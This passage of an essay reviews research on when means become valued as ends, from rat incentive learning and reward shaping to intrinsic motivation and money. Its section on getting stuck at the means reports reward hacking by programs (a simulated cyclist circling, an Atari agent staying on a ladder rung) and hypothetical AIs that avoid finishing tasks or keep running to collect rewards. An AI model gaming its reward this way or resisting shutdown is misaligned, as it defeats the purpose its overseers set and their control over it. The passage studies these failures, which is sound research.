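Salt-deprived rats seemed to know at once that salt would be good, while thirsty rats had to learn that sugar water would be good. Byrnes's proposed explanation relies on his own model of the brain, which he doesn't try to prove in his essay. Other researchers explain these results differently.

In the model, one part of the brain learns, and another part consists of innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part sends the innate part a general prediction of how well things are going, which resembles the critic's value function, and specific predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to arrive in the mouth. The innate part responds to these predictions according to the state of the body, and it can make whatever the animal is considering seem attractive or unattractive.

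This gives an animal two ways to adjust to a new need. It can learn from experience that drinking sugar water when thirsty goes well, after which thirst itself raises the general estimate. Or its innate circuits can respond differently to a specific prediction that hasn't changed. A rat expects salt when the stick appears, whether or not it needs any. When it lacks salt, innate circuits turn that expectation into attraction, even if the rat has never tasted salt in that state.

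Byrnes suggests that the second route works only when the outcome is very close, because specific predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction, while the general estimate can extend much further back. In the salt experiment, the spray came the moment the stick withdrew. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the tray, open a flap and drink. When it was deciding whether to press, its expectation of a drink may have been too weak for the innate circuits to respond to. In Byrnes's example, someone whose crush won't date them until they find a job may be motivated to spell-check a cover letter, but doing so doesn't make their heart race.

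His best evidence is an accidental finding from Balleine's first study of incentive learning, published in 1992. The rats had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food, and a change in hunger affected the two actions differently:

| Hunger in training | Hunger in the test | Pressing the lever | Opening the flap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Often | Rarely |
| Full | Hungry | Slowly | Often |

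How much the rats pressed matched how hungry they had been during training, while how much they opened the flap matched how hungry they were when tested. Byrnes acknowledges that the flap may just have smelled of food. But he reports that a more systematic study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered less for actions with almost immediate results than for actions whose results came later.

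Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science explains this differently. It distinguishes actions that depend on expecting an outcome, such as pressing a lever for food, from actions triggered by something present, such as approaching a smell. On this account, hunger and thirst directly affect only the second kind. Pressing a lever depends on the animal's preferences, and the animal has to learn from experience how those should change with its needs. The flap and the stick would both trigger approach, so the account fits both Balleine's experiment and the salt experiment. Byrnes doubts that this sort of distinction matters much to the rat, and points out that opening a flap is as much a learned action for reward as pressing a lever.

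The two explanations predict different results for a delayed version of the salt experiment. Suppose the spray came twenty seconds after the stick had withdrawn, and the rats had enough training to avoid the stick despite the delay. If Byrnes is right about delay, their expectation of salt would be weak when the stick appeared, and a sudden need for salt should do little to attract them to the stick. If the attraction depends instead on the stick triggering approach directly, they should still run to it.

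## When valuing the means helps a learner and when it harms

In Parkinson's experiment, rats worked for a cue that signalled sugar water even after sickness had put them off the sugar water itself. A planner that looked ahead to the sugar water would not have worked for the cue. Valuing a means for itself can still be useful to an animal or a program when planning takes too much computation or relies on beliefs about causes that are too poor to trust, but in some environments it is ruinous.

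### Too many futures to search

Rigoli argues that a chess player who tried to work out every possible continuation would face more positions than any brain could examine, and he suspects that hunting was no simpler for our ancestors. Subgoals make the search much smaller. Suppose a task takes ten steps, with three options at each step, so that there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. An agent that knows a good halfway point can search the five steps before it and the five steps after it separately, which is only 3⁵ + 3⁵ = 486 sequences. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program splits a task into subtasks, reduces the search in the same way.

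Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone walking from work to a post office. She rarely makes this trip, but she knows the way to a café roughly in that direction and can easily plan the rest from there. The detour may add a few steps but save her some thought. Correa and colleagues score a plan by counting its steps and the time an algorithm needs to find it. In a simple grid, a subgoal at the midpoint helped an algorithm that searched outwards systematically but hindered one that wandered at random, because a random walk often reaches the goal without passing through the midpoint.

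They also asked 806 people about subgoals in 30 small networks of places. The answers fitted this account better than two rival theories of how people ought to divide tasks, but a simple rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted best.

None of these subgoals has to be an end in itself. If the post office is closed, the walker has no reason to go to the café on the way there. Limited computation therefore explains why people aim at subgoals, but not why they would want them for their own sake. Rigoli also suggests that some means, such as money, are useful in nearly every situation, so an agent can save even more effort by seeking them without checking what they are for. This works only if checking would seldom change the decision, which is more plausible for money than for the café.

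### Wanting food instead of descendants

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, yet animals want food, warmth and sex. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that an animal with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about descendants. If its understanding is imperfect, a direct liking for things like food can help.

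In their model, an animal can accept an option, such as a risky meal, or reject it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is *p* if the animal eats and *q* if it doesn't, and the animal has only rough estimates of both. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth *y* in itself, so *y* plays the role of the residue *r* in the ticket sum. The animal eats if

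*y* + (estimate of *p* − estimate of *q*) > 0

Selection favours whichever *y* leads to the most successes. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *y* is zero only if eating and not eating really are equally good, on average, in the cases where the animal judges them equal.

In one of their examples, *p* can be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely, and the animal knows it exactly. Not eating always gives a one-in-three chance of success, but the animal's estimate of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. The best value of *y* is then 1/3. Here is how often animals with different tastes would succeed:

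| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No taste for eating (*y* = 0) | 50% |
| Best taste for eating (*y* = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Taste so strong that it always eats (*y* = 1) | 50% |
| Perfect knowledge, no taste for eating | 55.6% |

A moderate taste for the means recovers nearly half of what the animal loses through ignorance, but a very strong taste is no better than none because the animal then ignores what it does know.

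Samuelson and Swinkels's result depends on the assumption that the animal has to interpret all its information by one rule. Without it, selection could improve the animal's beliefs instead. They defend the assumption by arguing that small mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. An animal can't learn the connection between nutrients and healthy births from its own experience either, at least not soon enough to be useful. They credit Arthur Robson with a related argument from 2001, that an animal has too few descendants to learn much from counting them.

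This account predicts that an animal's direct liking for a means should make up for what the animal fails to understand, however valuable the means is. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. Similarly, Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp where one crossing in 1,000 ends in a fatal snakebite with a mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but most people who eat it get a warning and can stop. Someone who keeps crossing the swamp gets no warning before the fatal bite, so an inborn fear of snakes is more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms.

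The best strength of a taste can also vary with the situation. A hunter may judge the danger of today's hunt well but the risk of a famine next year poorly. It would then be useful for him to want meat more when it is in front of him than when he still has to hunt for it. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

These tastes are not acquired ends, though. Selection favors a taste for food because eating helps animals leave descendants, but no hungry animal starts out wanting descendants and then comes to like food because food helps produce them. Mill claimed that this kind of change happens with money within one person's life, and the model supports him only by analogy. An animal that understands causes poorly might benefit from continuing to value whatever has usually preceded food, even against its own reasoning, but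 Samuelson and Swinkels do not model that kind of learning.

### A reward for not being thirsty

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a similar idea by searching for the reward functions that worked best in simulated worlds. One world was a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. A program moved around the grid and learned by a close relative of the temporal-difference rule. Singh and colleagues compared reward functions by the program's fitness, which rose by one point for each step without hunger. Eating stopped its hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the program couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

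Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. These were the rewards in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The program was hungry almost all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst carried an extra penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. But programs with a large penalty drank so much that they didn't eat often enough.

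With unlimited time, the learning rule would find the best behaviour even if only food were rewarding. But the program had just 75,000 steps, and the penalty for thirst helped it find a good routine sooner. The program had to learn where the water was, because the location changed from one world to the next. Staying free of thirst was worthwhile in every world, and the reward function supplied that fact. Sorg, Singh and Lewis likewise argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen rewards can make up for a learner's limitations.

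The experiment does not show that the program had to value water for its own sake. Singh and colleagues searched only reward functions that attached a fixed reward to each state, so they never compared the penalty with a temporary bonus for moving towards water. The right kind of bonus can guide a learner without giving it a new final goal.

### A bonus that changes nothing in the long run

Programmers often add rewards for partial progress, which can produce absurd results. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

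Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, as in the temporal-difference rule. The theorem is that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.) The reason is that the learner gains a situation's potential on arriving and loses the same amount on leaving. Over a whole course of action everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation, which is the same whatever the learner does. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment.

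Suppose a chimpanzee is next to a vending machine, with a token at its feet. It can pick up the token, then either drop it or exchange it for a grape worth 1, which ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, picking up the token and exchanging it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Repeatedly picking it up and dropping it forever is worth 0.

If each pick-up also earns a plain bonus of 0.3, the meal is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The loop earns the bonus on every second step, for a total of 0.3 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.3 ÷ 0.19, or about 1.58, so the chimpanzee does better by never eating.

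A shaping bonus of the same size comes from assigning a potential of 1/3 to holding the token and 0 to everything else. Picking up the token then adds 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 to the reward, and dropping it subtracts 1/3. This penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.3 at the time of the pick-up and cancels the bonus exactly. Exchanging the token also subtracts 1/3, which brings the value of the meal back to 0.9.

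| What the chimpanzee does | No bonus | Plain bonus of 0.2 | Plain bonus of 0.3 | Shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the token and exchanges it | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Picks up the token and drops it forever | 0 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 0 |

A plain bonus does no harm here if it stays below about 0.21. Above that, playing with the token is better than eating.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaping bonus has the same effect on learning as higher starting values. With the bonus, the chimpanzee would learn as if it had started out valuing tokens highly, and experience could then correct that value. This can speed up learning considerably. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, which Klassen describes, a program had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.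 So a learner can benefit from subgoals without wanting them for their own sake. However, the loop of picking up and dropping a token is pointless only if dropping it feels as bad as picking it up felt good, and an animal's brain may not balance the two so exactly.

### Getting stuck at the means

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when a reward function mixes up ends and means. Their opening example is an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them for her health but the assistant concludes that she likes the taste, it will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

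To show how badly this can go, they describe an environment with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. From there, the agent always returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximize average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so it earns 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

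Marklund and colleagues then replace the true reward with a mixture of reward and value, here the value of each state to an agent that acts as well as possible. The table gives values relative to the common state, and shows the rewards the agent would receive if value made up 10% or 15% of the mixture:

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with 10% value | Mixture with 15% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
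| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. When value makes up 10% of the mixture, a full round appears to earn about 1.2 per step and staying at the instrumental goal 0.8, so the agent moves on and does as well as possible. At 15%, a round appears to earn 1.3 per step and staying 1.7, so the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 on every step from then on. At about 13%, the outcome switches directly from the best result to the worst.

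Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny share of value can have this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. A 1% share is enough if ε is below 1/300 and M is above 90,000. They identify two features that make an environment dangerous. Some high-reward states can't be visited often, and some high-value states with rewards well below average can be visited as often as the agent likes. They prove the result only for the three-state example, though they expect it to hold much more widely.

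A reward function can contain value because a designer adds bonuses for progress, or because a program learns it from people's choices. People often choose things for what will come later, so a program that takes those choices as signs of immediate reward will mistake value for reward. In the simplest case, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, Marklund and colleagues show that it learns only the value function. With an ε of 1/15, the agent then gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.1. The error is avoidable in principle, since *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a program with a better model of choice can work out a person's ends.

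In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success and finishing the level would have ended those rewards.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion briefly at first, then for longer. A program rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer ones, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end. In another of their hypothetical cases, a program is rewarded for taking steps towards its own shutdown, which gives it a reason to keep running so that it can take more of them.

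### When the mistake is mild

Rewarding a means does little harm if the agent can reach the end often. Suppose the agent in the three-state example always left the common state at the first attempt (ε = 1). A round would take three steps. Even if the reward function consisted entirely of value, the agent would keep moving on, because a full round would appear to earn 6.7 per step, compared with 6.3 for staying at the instrumental goal.

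The mistake also does little harm if the agent can't repeat the means. A token that the machine keeps can't be picked up again, and an agent forced to leave the instrumental goal after one step would go on to the terminal goal. Getting stuck does less harm if the means is pleasant in itself. A small enough error makes no difference. For example, with an M of 20 and an ε of 1/15, the agent moves on as long as its reward function assigns the instrumental goal a reward of no more than 1.25.

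What earns the reward also matters. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper by Bradley Knox and colleagues in which the reward depends on how good an action is compared with the best one available. This reward preserves the best policy and is equivalent to a shaping bonus that uses each situation's value as its potential. An agent on the top rung would earn nothing for having reached it and would lose reward by waiting. In tests, though, programs did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this comparison.

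Designers may be able to repair a faulty reward function without starting again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that learns a correction from preferences between what a program does under a hand-written reward function and what a reference program does. When the preferences contradict the original rewards, the method tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour and leave the reward for the preferred behaviour unchanged. In the chimpanzee's loop, this would mean cutting the bonus for picking up the token. The method worked well in four simulated tasks, using simulated rather than human preferences.

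A learner with only a cached value for the means should eventually stop pursuing them, because that value fades when no reward follows. The program on the ladder remained stuck because its reward function kept rewarding it for staying there. An animal that acquired an end in the strong sense would risk getting stuck in the same way, unless the end also faded.

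## Work, money and other means that people come to enjoy

A student who takes a kitchen job for the wages may look forward to her shifts within a year. Psychologists use the term intrinsic motivation for wanting to do an activity for its own sake. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) propose a means-ends fusion theory. They argue that this motivation depends on how closely a person connects the activity with its goal, with a closer connection making the activity feel more like an end.

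### When an activity and its goal feel like one thing

Fishbach and Woolley (2022), in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, give the example of a stroll in the park. Someone out for a stroll can only explain that she wanted one. If she is crossing the park to get to work, she has another reason, and she paces herself to arrive on time without getting too sweaty. Most activities fall somewhere in between. For example, an employee who happily takes a report home still works partly for her salary.

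The main rival is self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people are born with needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others, and learn to want money, status and power. Its followers often treat activities that serve the inborn needs as the intrinsically motivated ones. Fishbach and Woolley think any activity can be intrinsically motivated. A gambler may love pulling the lever even though he is pursuing money, while a traveller who gets vaccinated before a trip is pursuing curiosity but doesn't enjoy the injection.

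Kruglanski and colleagues propose that an activity fuses with its goal when the two are repeatedly paired, uniquely linked, and similar, and when the activity achieves the goal quickly. They expect a fused activity to take on the feelings that go with its goal, such as excitement or relief, and to seem more useful for reaching it.

This last prediction makes it unclear which version of the hypothesis the theory supports. If an activity appeals to someone because it seems so useful, she should lose interest once she no longer wants the goal. In the ticket sum, *p* × *E* + *r*, fusion could raise either her estimate of *p*, the chance that the means brings about the end, or *r*, the value of the means in itself. The activity might feel like an end in either case.

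### Pairing, uniqueness and similarity

As evidence for repeated pairing, Fishbach and Woolley cite pigeons that become visibly excited while pecking for food. They suggest that the pigeons value pecking as an end in itself, but the pigeons may just be excited about the food. They also describe a 2021 study by Melnikoff and colleagues, in which people clicked on tiles to win a bonus. The more strongly clicking was associated with winning, the more absorbing people found the game. But the bonus was still available, so people may have been absorbed in winning it rather than in the clicking itself.

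Some of the evidence on uniqueness comes from a 2014 study by Michal Maimaran and Fishbach. Children aged three to five ate less of a food (carrots or crackers) when told it would help them read or count. According to Fishbach and Woolley, the extra purpose weakened the link between eating and enjoying the taste. The children may instead have suspected that adults only praise the benefits of food that tastes bad.

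A study of college cafeterias found that diners took almost 30% less of a dish labelled "Healthy Choice Turnips" than of one labelled "Herb 'n' Honey Balsamic Glazed Turnips". This is weaker evidence, because the second label also makes the dish sound nicer.

On similarity, Fishbach and Woolley cite a 2005 study by Ran Kivetz, in which people were motivated to earn CDs for rating songs and DVDs for rating films. The study shows which rewards suit which tasks, but not whether people came to enjoy rating songs for its own sake.

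### Paying people sooner

The best evidence for the theory concerns quick rewards. Woolley and Fishbach (2018) reported five studies in *It's about time*. In one, people who thought about what they were learning while they watched a late-night news show were more intrinsically motivated to watch it than people who thought about using the information later.

Other studies varied when people received a bonus. Kelley (2018), in *It's about time: Immediate rewards boost workplace motivation*, describes one in which people looked for differences between two pictures. Some expected a bonus straight after the task, and others expected the same bonus a month later. The share of people who continued after the reward had ended was almost 20% higher with the immediate bonus. In a reading task, 35% more people carried on reading when the bonus was immediate, and 19% more did when it was larger.

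Continuing without pay is a useful test because people know the activity will bring no more money (*p* is zero), so something else must keep them going. But in these studies, people who continued could finish a story or find the last difference, and people often dislike leaving a task unfinished. Faster payment may have made them more eager to finish without making them value reading or puzzles for their own sake.

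Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, repeated and extended this work with Chinese university students, who read extracts from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Everyone received a basic payment. Some also expected a bonus of 5 yuan immediately, and others expected it after a delay, usually three days. The students then answered questions about their interest and enjoyment, and about whether they would continue reading. The table gives their average scores out of 7:

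| Experiment | When students answered | Promised an early bonus | Promised a late bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Before receiving any bonus | 5.15 | 4.41 |
| Second reading | Three days later, after only the early group had received the bonus | 5.18 | 4.41 |
| Swapped dates | Just after learning that the two groups' payment dates had been swapped | 5.56 | 4.78 |
| Swapped dates, second reading | Three days later, after only the group first promised a late bonus had received it | 5.56 | 4.74 |
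| Different amounts | Before receiving any bonus | 6.10 | 5.33 |

The replication had 87 students, including 29 who were offered no bonus and scored 3.77. The next two experiments had 58 students each, and the last had 144.

The second reading is the most interesting result for the strong version of the hypothesis. By then the early group had received their bonus and expected nothing more, while the late group were about to get theirs. If the students' interest had depended on money still to come, the late group should have been more interested. Swapping the dates was meant to rule out the possibility that students mistook their pleasure at the coming bonus for an interest in reading. Students first promised an early bonus remained more interested even after learning that they would have to wait.

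These results are less secure than they look. With 29 people in each group and a difference of this size, a comparison should reach statistical significance only about half the time. Yet all four comparisons between groups of this size did, with *p*-values from 0.027 to 0.048, so the true effect may well be smaller. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have worked by putting students in a good mood.

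The last experiment was larger and gave a clearer result. It also helps answer the objection that an early bonus works only because people value it more than a delayed one. In a separate survey, students wanted an average of about 5.46 yuan to wait three days instead of getting 5 yuan now, so the delay reduced the bonus's value by only about 8%. If value explained the effect, raising the bonus from 5 to 7 yuan should have increased interest much more than paying it early. But the larger bonus raised interest by 0.39 points, which was not statistically significant, while paying early raised it by 0.77.

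Liu and colleagues did not make the money worthless, and their students read only twice, so they could not tell a lasting residue from a cached value, which would fade only after more unrewarded readings.

### Liking that follows the current goal

Ratings of enjoyment are also hard to interpret because liking changes with what people currently need. Melissa Ferguson and John Bargh (2004) flashed words such as "water" on a screen and timed how quickly people then classified other words as good or bad. The response times suggested that thirsty people automatically reacted more positively to words for drinks than people who had just drunk something.

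A need can also make unrelated things less appealing. Miguel Brendl, Arthur Markman and Claude Messner reported in 2003 that smokers who wanted a cigarette bought fewer raffle tickets for a cash prize than smokers who had just had one. Cash can buy cigarettes, but a raffle prize usually arrives too late to relieve a craving.

Both findings fit the weak version of the hypothesis, as does Wolfe's finding that thirsty chimpanzees chose the chips that bought water. They also suggest that someone who enjoys a task just before being paid may stop enjoying it once she has the money. This objection applies less to the students in Liu and colleagues' second reading who had already received their bonus.

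### Enjoyment and persistence

People who come to enjoy a means may pursue it more reliably than people who think only about the end. Fishbach and Woolley describe an experiment in which some gym-goers chose the weight-lifting exercise they most enjoyed and others chose the one they thought most effective. The first group did around 50% more repetitions, although the exercises were similarly difficult.

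In another experiment, people either rated photos of cute animals for 30 cents a minute or counted letters for 40 cents. About half of those who had a choice picked counting. But when the researchers assigned the tasks, people who rated photos earned more despite the lower rate, because they enjoyed the work more and kept going longer.

Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, recruited 2,000 American adults who had made New Year's resolutions. They surveyed them again roughly every four months, and 577 completed all four surveys. At the start, people rated their resolutions an average of 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness and importance, and 5.41 for enjoyment and engagement. Those who enjoyed their resolution more reported more success at the next survey. The relationship was modest at first (a standardized coefficient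 of 0.22) and weaker later (0.10 and 0.08). Initial importance ratings did not predict success at the first follow-up.

Ratings of importance were less able to predict anything, because most people rated it near the top of the scale. But enjoyment also predicted persistence in China and the number of steps Americans walked over two weeks. In a final experiment, increasing people's intrinsic motivation made them engage more with a health app over a day.

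These studies show that enjoyment helps people persist with activities they took up for another reason, but not that the other reason produced the enjoyment. For example, someone who resolves to run for her health may already like running.

### Rewards that spoil an activity

The strongest evidence against fusion theory comes from experiments in which a reward made people less interested in an activity. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked to draw. They promised some a "Good Player" award for drawing and gave others the same award as a surprise. A week or two later, when no award was offered, the children who had been promised one spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others. The surprise award did not reduce the children's interest in drawing.

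Psychologists call this the undermining effect. It complicates the ticket sum, because the award gave the children a new reason to draw but seems to have reduced *r*.

Lepper and colleagues thought the children had come to see the award as their reason for drawing. Self-determination theorists instead argue that rewards feel controlling and so threaten people's sense of autonomy. Or drawing without an award may have seemed dull by contrast.

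Reviews disagree about how common the effect is. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, report that a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan found that rewards undermined intrinsic motivation in many circumstances, measured both by what people did with free time and by how interested they said they were. A 2001 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce found that rewards tied to how well people performed increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference.

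The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Cameron and colleagues also found that tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks when people expected the rewards and got them largely regardless of how well they did. Deci and colleagues found that praise could increase interest. The undermining effect is probably real, but limited to certain rewards for activities that people already enjoy.

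Fishbach and Woolley explain undermining as dilution. The children originally drew to express themselves, and the award weakened the connection between drawing and self-expression by giving drawing a second purpose. Once the award was no longer available, only the weakened connection remained. Paid work is different because people expect to be paid for it. In an interview with Michael Rucker, Woolley said that undermining affects only activities that are interesting to begin with and not already associated with rewards. A 2014 study by Tanjim Hossain and King King Li supports the second condition. A small payment reduced people's interest in a task described as a favour, but not in the same task described as additional work.

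Dilution predicts that people will lose interest in an activity after gaining and then losing a second purpose for it, even if nobody rewards or controls them. Tory Higgins and colleagues tested something close to this in 1995 with a booklet that combined reading and colouring. Children enjoyed the combination, but they were less interested in either activity alone after the researchers removed the other. Payment or control can't easily explain this result, but a contrast effect can, since half of an enjoyable booklet may be disappointing after the whole.

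The theory is less useful for predicting when a second purpose will do harm. Fishbach and Woolley cite a study of West Point cadets in which those who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate than those who wanted only to develop themselves. But they also cite evidence that paid firefighters signed up for more overtime if they both enjoyed the work and wanted to help people. They argue that extra goals do less harm when they don't change the meaning of the original reason, and that having too few goals can make an activity seem not worth the effort. Without a way to measure this meaning in advance, the theory is compatible with either result.

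Two of the theory's conditions can also conflict. If an experimenter gave children a star the moment they finished each drawing, the quick reward should strengthen the connection between drawing and stars, but giving drawing a second purpose should weaken its connection with self-expression. The theory doesn't predict which effect would be larger. Comparing quick stars, delayed stars and no stars would help settle this. The experiments on early bonuses don't settle it, because they used people who were already being paid.

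### Discovering that the work is interesting

Bardach and Murayama suggest another way for a rewarded activity to become enjoyable. A student may begin learning to program because she wants a well-paid job. As she learns, she notices new gaps in her knowledge, sees more value in the subject and becomes better able to learn the rest. Satisfying her curiosity is rewarding in itself, so she continues. Bardach and Murayama warn that further outside rewards may interfere once this has happened.

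On this account, the money gets her to start programming, but its value doesn't transfer to the work. She resembles Allport's student, who chose a course because it met at a convenient hour and then became absorbed in the subject. Fusion theory gives the reward a larger role, because the pleasure of being paid becomes part of how the work feels.

The two accounts should predict different results for a task with nothing to discover, such as copying out random digits. If prompt payment made people want to keep copying after the payments ended, that would favour fusion. If prompt payment had this effect only for tasks like reading and puzzles, people may just have discovered something they liked. Even then, the reward could matter, because people who expect it soon may attend more closely to the task.

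### Money as a tool and as a drug

Money is the obvious test case for both versions of the hypothesis, but it is hard to explain in evolutionary terms. Lea and Webley (2006) point out in *Money as tool, money as drug* that most strong human motives helped our ancestors survive or reproduce and have counterparts in other animals. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a specific desire for it. Yet people from cultures without money quickly start using it when they move to places that have it.

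Lea and Webley compare two explanations of why people want money. According to their Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for other things. This is the weak version of the hypothesis applied to money. According to their Drug Theory, money affects the mind as some natural reward does, but without the benefit that made that reward worth wanting. Similarly, saccharin tastes sweet but doesn't nourish, and a male grayling butterfly will pursue a cardboard disc as if it were a female. They think money is a "cognitive drug", which works through what people understand, as erotic fiction does.

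Drug Theory includes the strong version of the hypothesis but is broader. Lea and Webley count both Allport's and Skinner's accounts of money as drug theories. They themselves propose that money exploits instincts for trading and for playing with objects. Someone who likes coins because she enjoys handling and swapping things could have liked them before learning that they were useful. She would then value coins as an end, but not because of their usefulness.

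As part of their evidence, Lea and Webley cite a 2004 brain-imaging experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues. The prospect of immediate money activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though the money was in tokens for an online bookshop whose goods would arrive days later. Lea and Webley regard this as the opposite of what Tool Theory predicts. But dopamine neurons in monkeys also come to respond to a light that merely predicts juice, so a learned value that depends on later goods could produce an immediate response too.

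*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the distinction between tools and drugs is too vague to explain much about money, since it is unclear how it applies even to food, sex and actual drugs. Lea and Webley had already conceded that either metaphor could probably be stretched to cover all the evidence. In a reply to their critics, they maintained that money is best seen as both a tool and a drug.

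A devaluation test would be more informative. Suppose a government withdrew a banknote, and people knew that no bank or shop would ever accept it again. If they still worked to earn the notes, and didn't want them as souvenirs or hope to sell them to collectors, Tool Theory could not explain why. If they lost interest after earning a few, they might have had only a cached value for the notes.

Money also presents a problem for fusion theory because it serves many goals, so dilution should weaken its connection with each. Skinner instead expected that pairing money with many rewards would make it especially powerful. The sociologist Georg Simmel likewise argued in 1900 that people come to desire money for itself because it has so many uses. Defenders of fusion theory could reply that money is closely connected with a single goal, becoming rich. But if we can combine many goals into one whenever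 an activity remains attractive, the uniqueness of the connection between a means and a goal no longer predicts much.

### Working longer for points

People can also pursue a means at the expense of the end without having learned to value the means. In *Medium maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) offered students a choice between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla, generally the more popular flavour.

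Other students could earn 60 points for a six-minute task or 100 points for a seven-minute task. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla ice cream, or 100 points for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same as before, but more than half of these students chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

Points can create what Hsee and colleagues call an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look better than 60 even when they buy nothing better. They also found that points and similar rewards can make an uncertain outcome seem certain, or make diminishing returns on extra effort seem steady.

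The students had not spent months exchanging these points for things they liked, so repeated pairing can't explain the points' appeal. They probably applied the rule that more is better, which usually works for money and exam marks. The larger number may have distorted their estimate of what the work would ultimately bring them, without making them value the points for their own sake. Spiller and Ariely (2018) observe that researchers studying related effects, such as people valuing the same sum differently as one banknote or several, also assume that the value of money still depends on what it can buy.

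A second round of choices could help show whether the students made a mistake or had come to value the points themselves. The experimenters could let the students eat their ice cream, remind them what each option gets them and offer the same choice again. Students who had only been misled by the numbers should switch to the six-minute task, while students who wanted the points for their own sake should choose the seven-minute one again.

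## Preferences that come from other people, from choosing and from familiarity

The students in the ice-cream experiment worked for points they could exchange for something. People also come to want things that have never earned them anything. A child wants the toy another child is playing with, a voter likes a candidate more after voting for her, and someone who hears a tune every day comes to like it. If usefulness can't explain these preferences, the instrumental hypothesis can account for only part of what people want.

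### Learning what to want from other people

Rigoli treats the simplest kind of social learning as ordinary conditioned reinforcement, with other people supplying the reward. If parents give a child cake whenever she passes an exam, she may come to value passing, just as a rat comes to value a light that precedes food.

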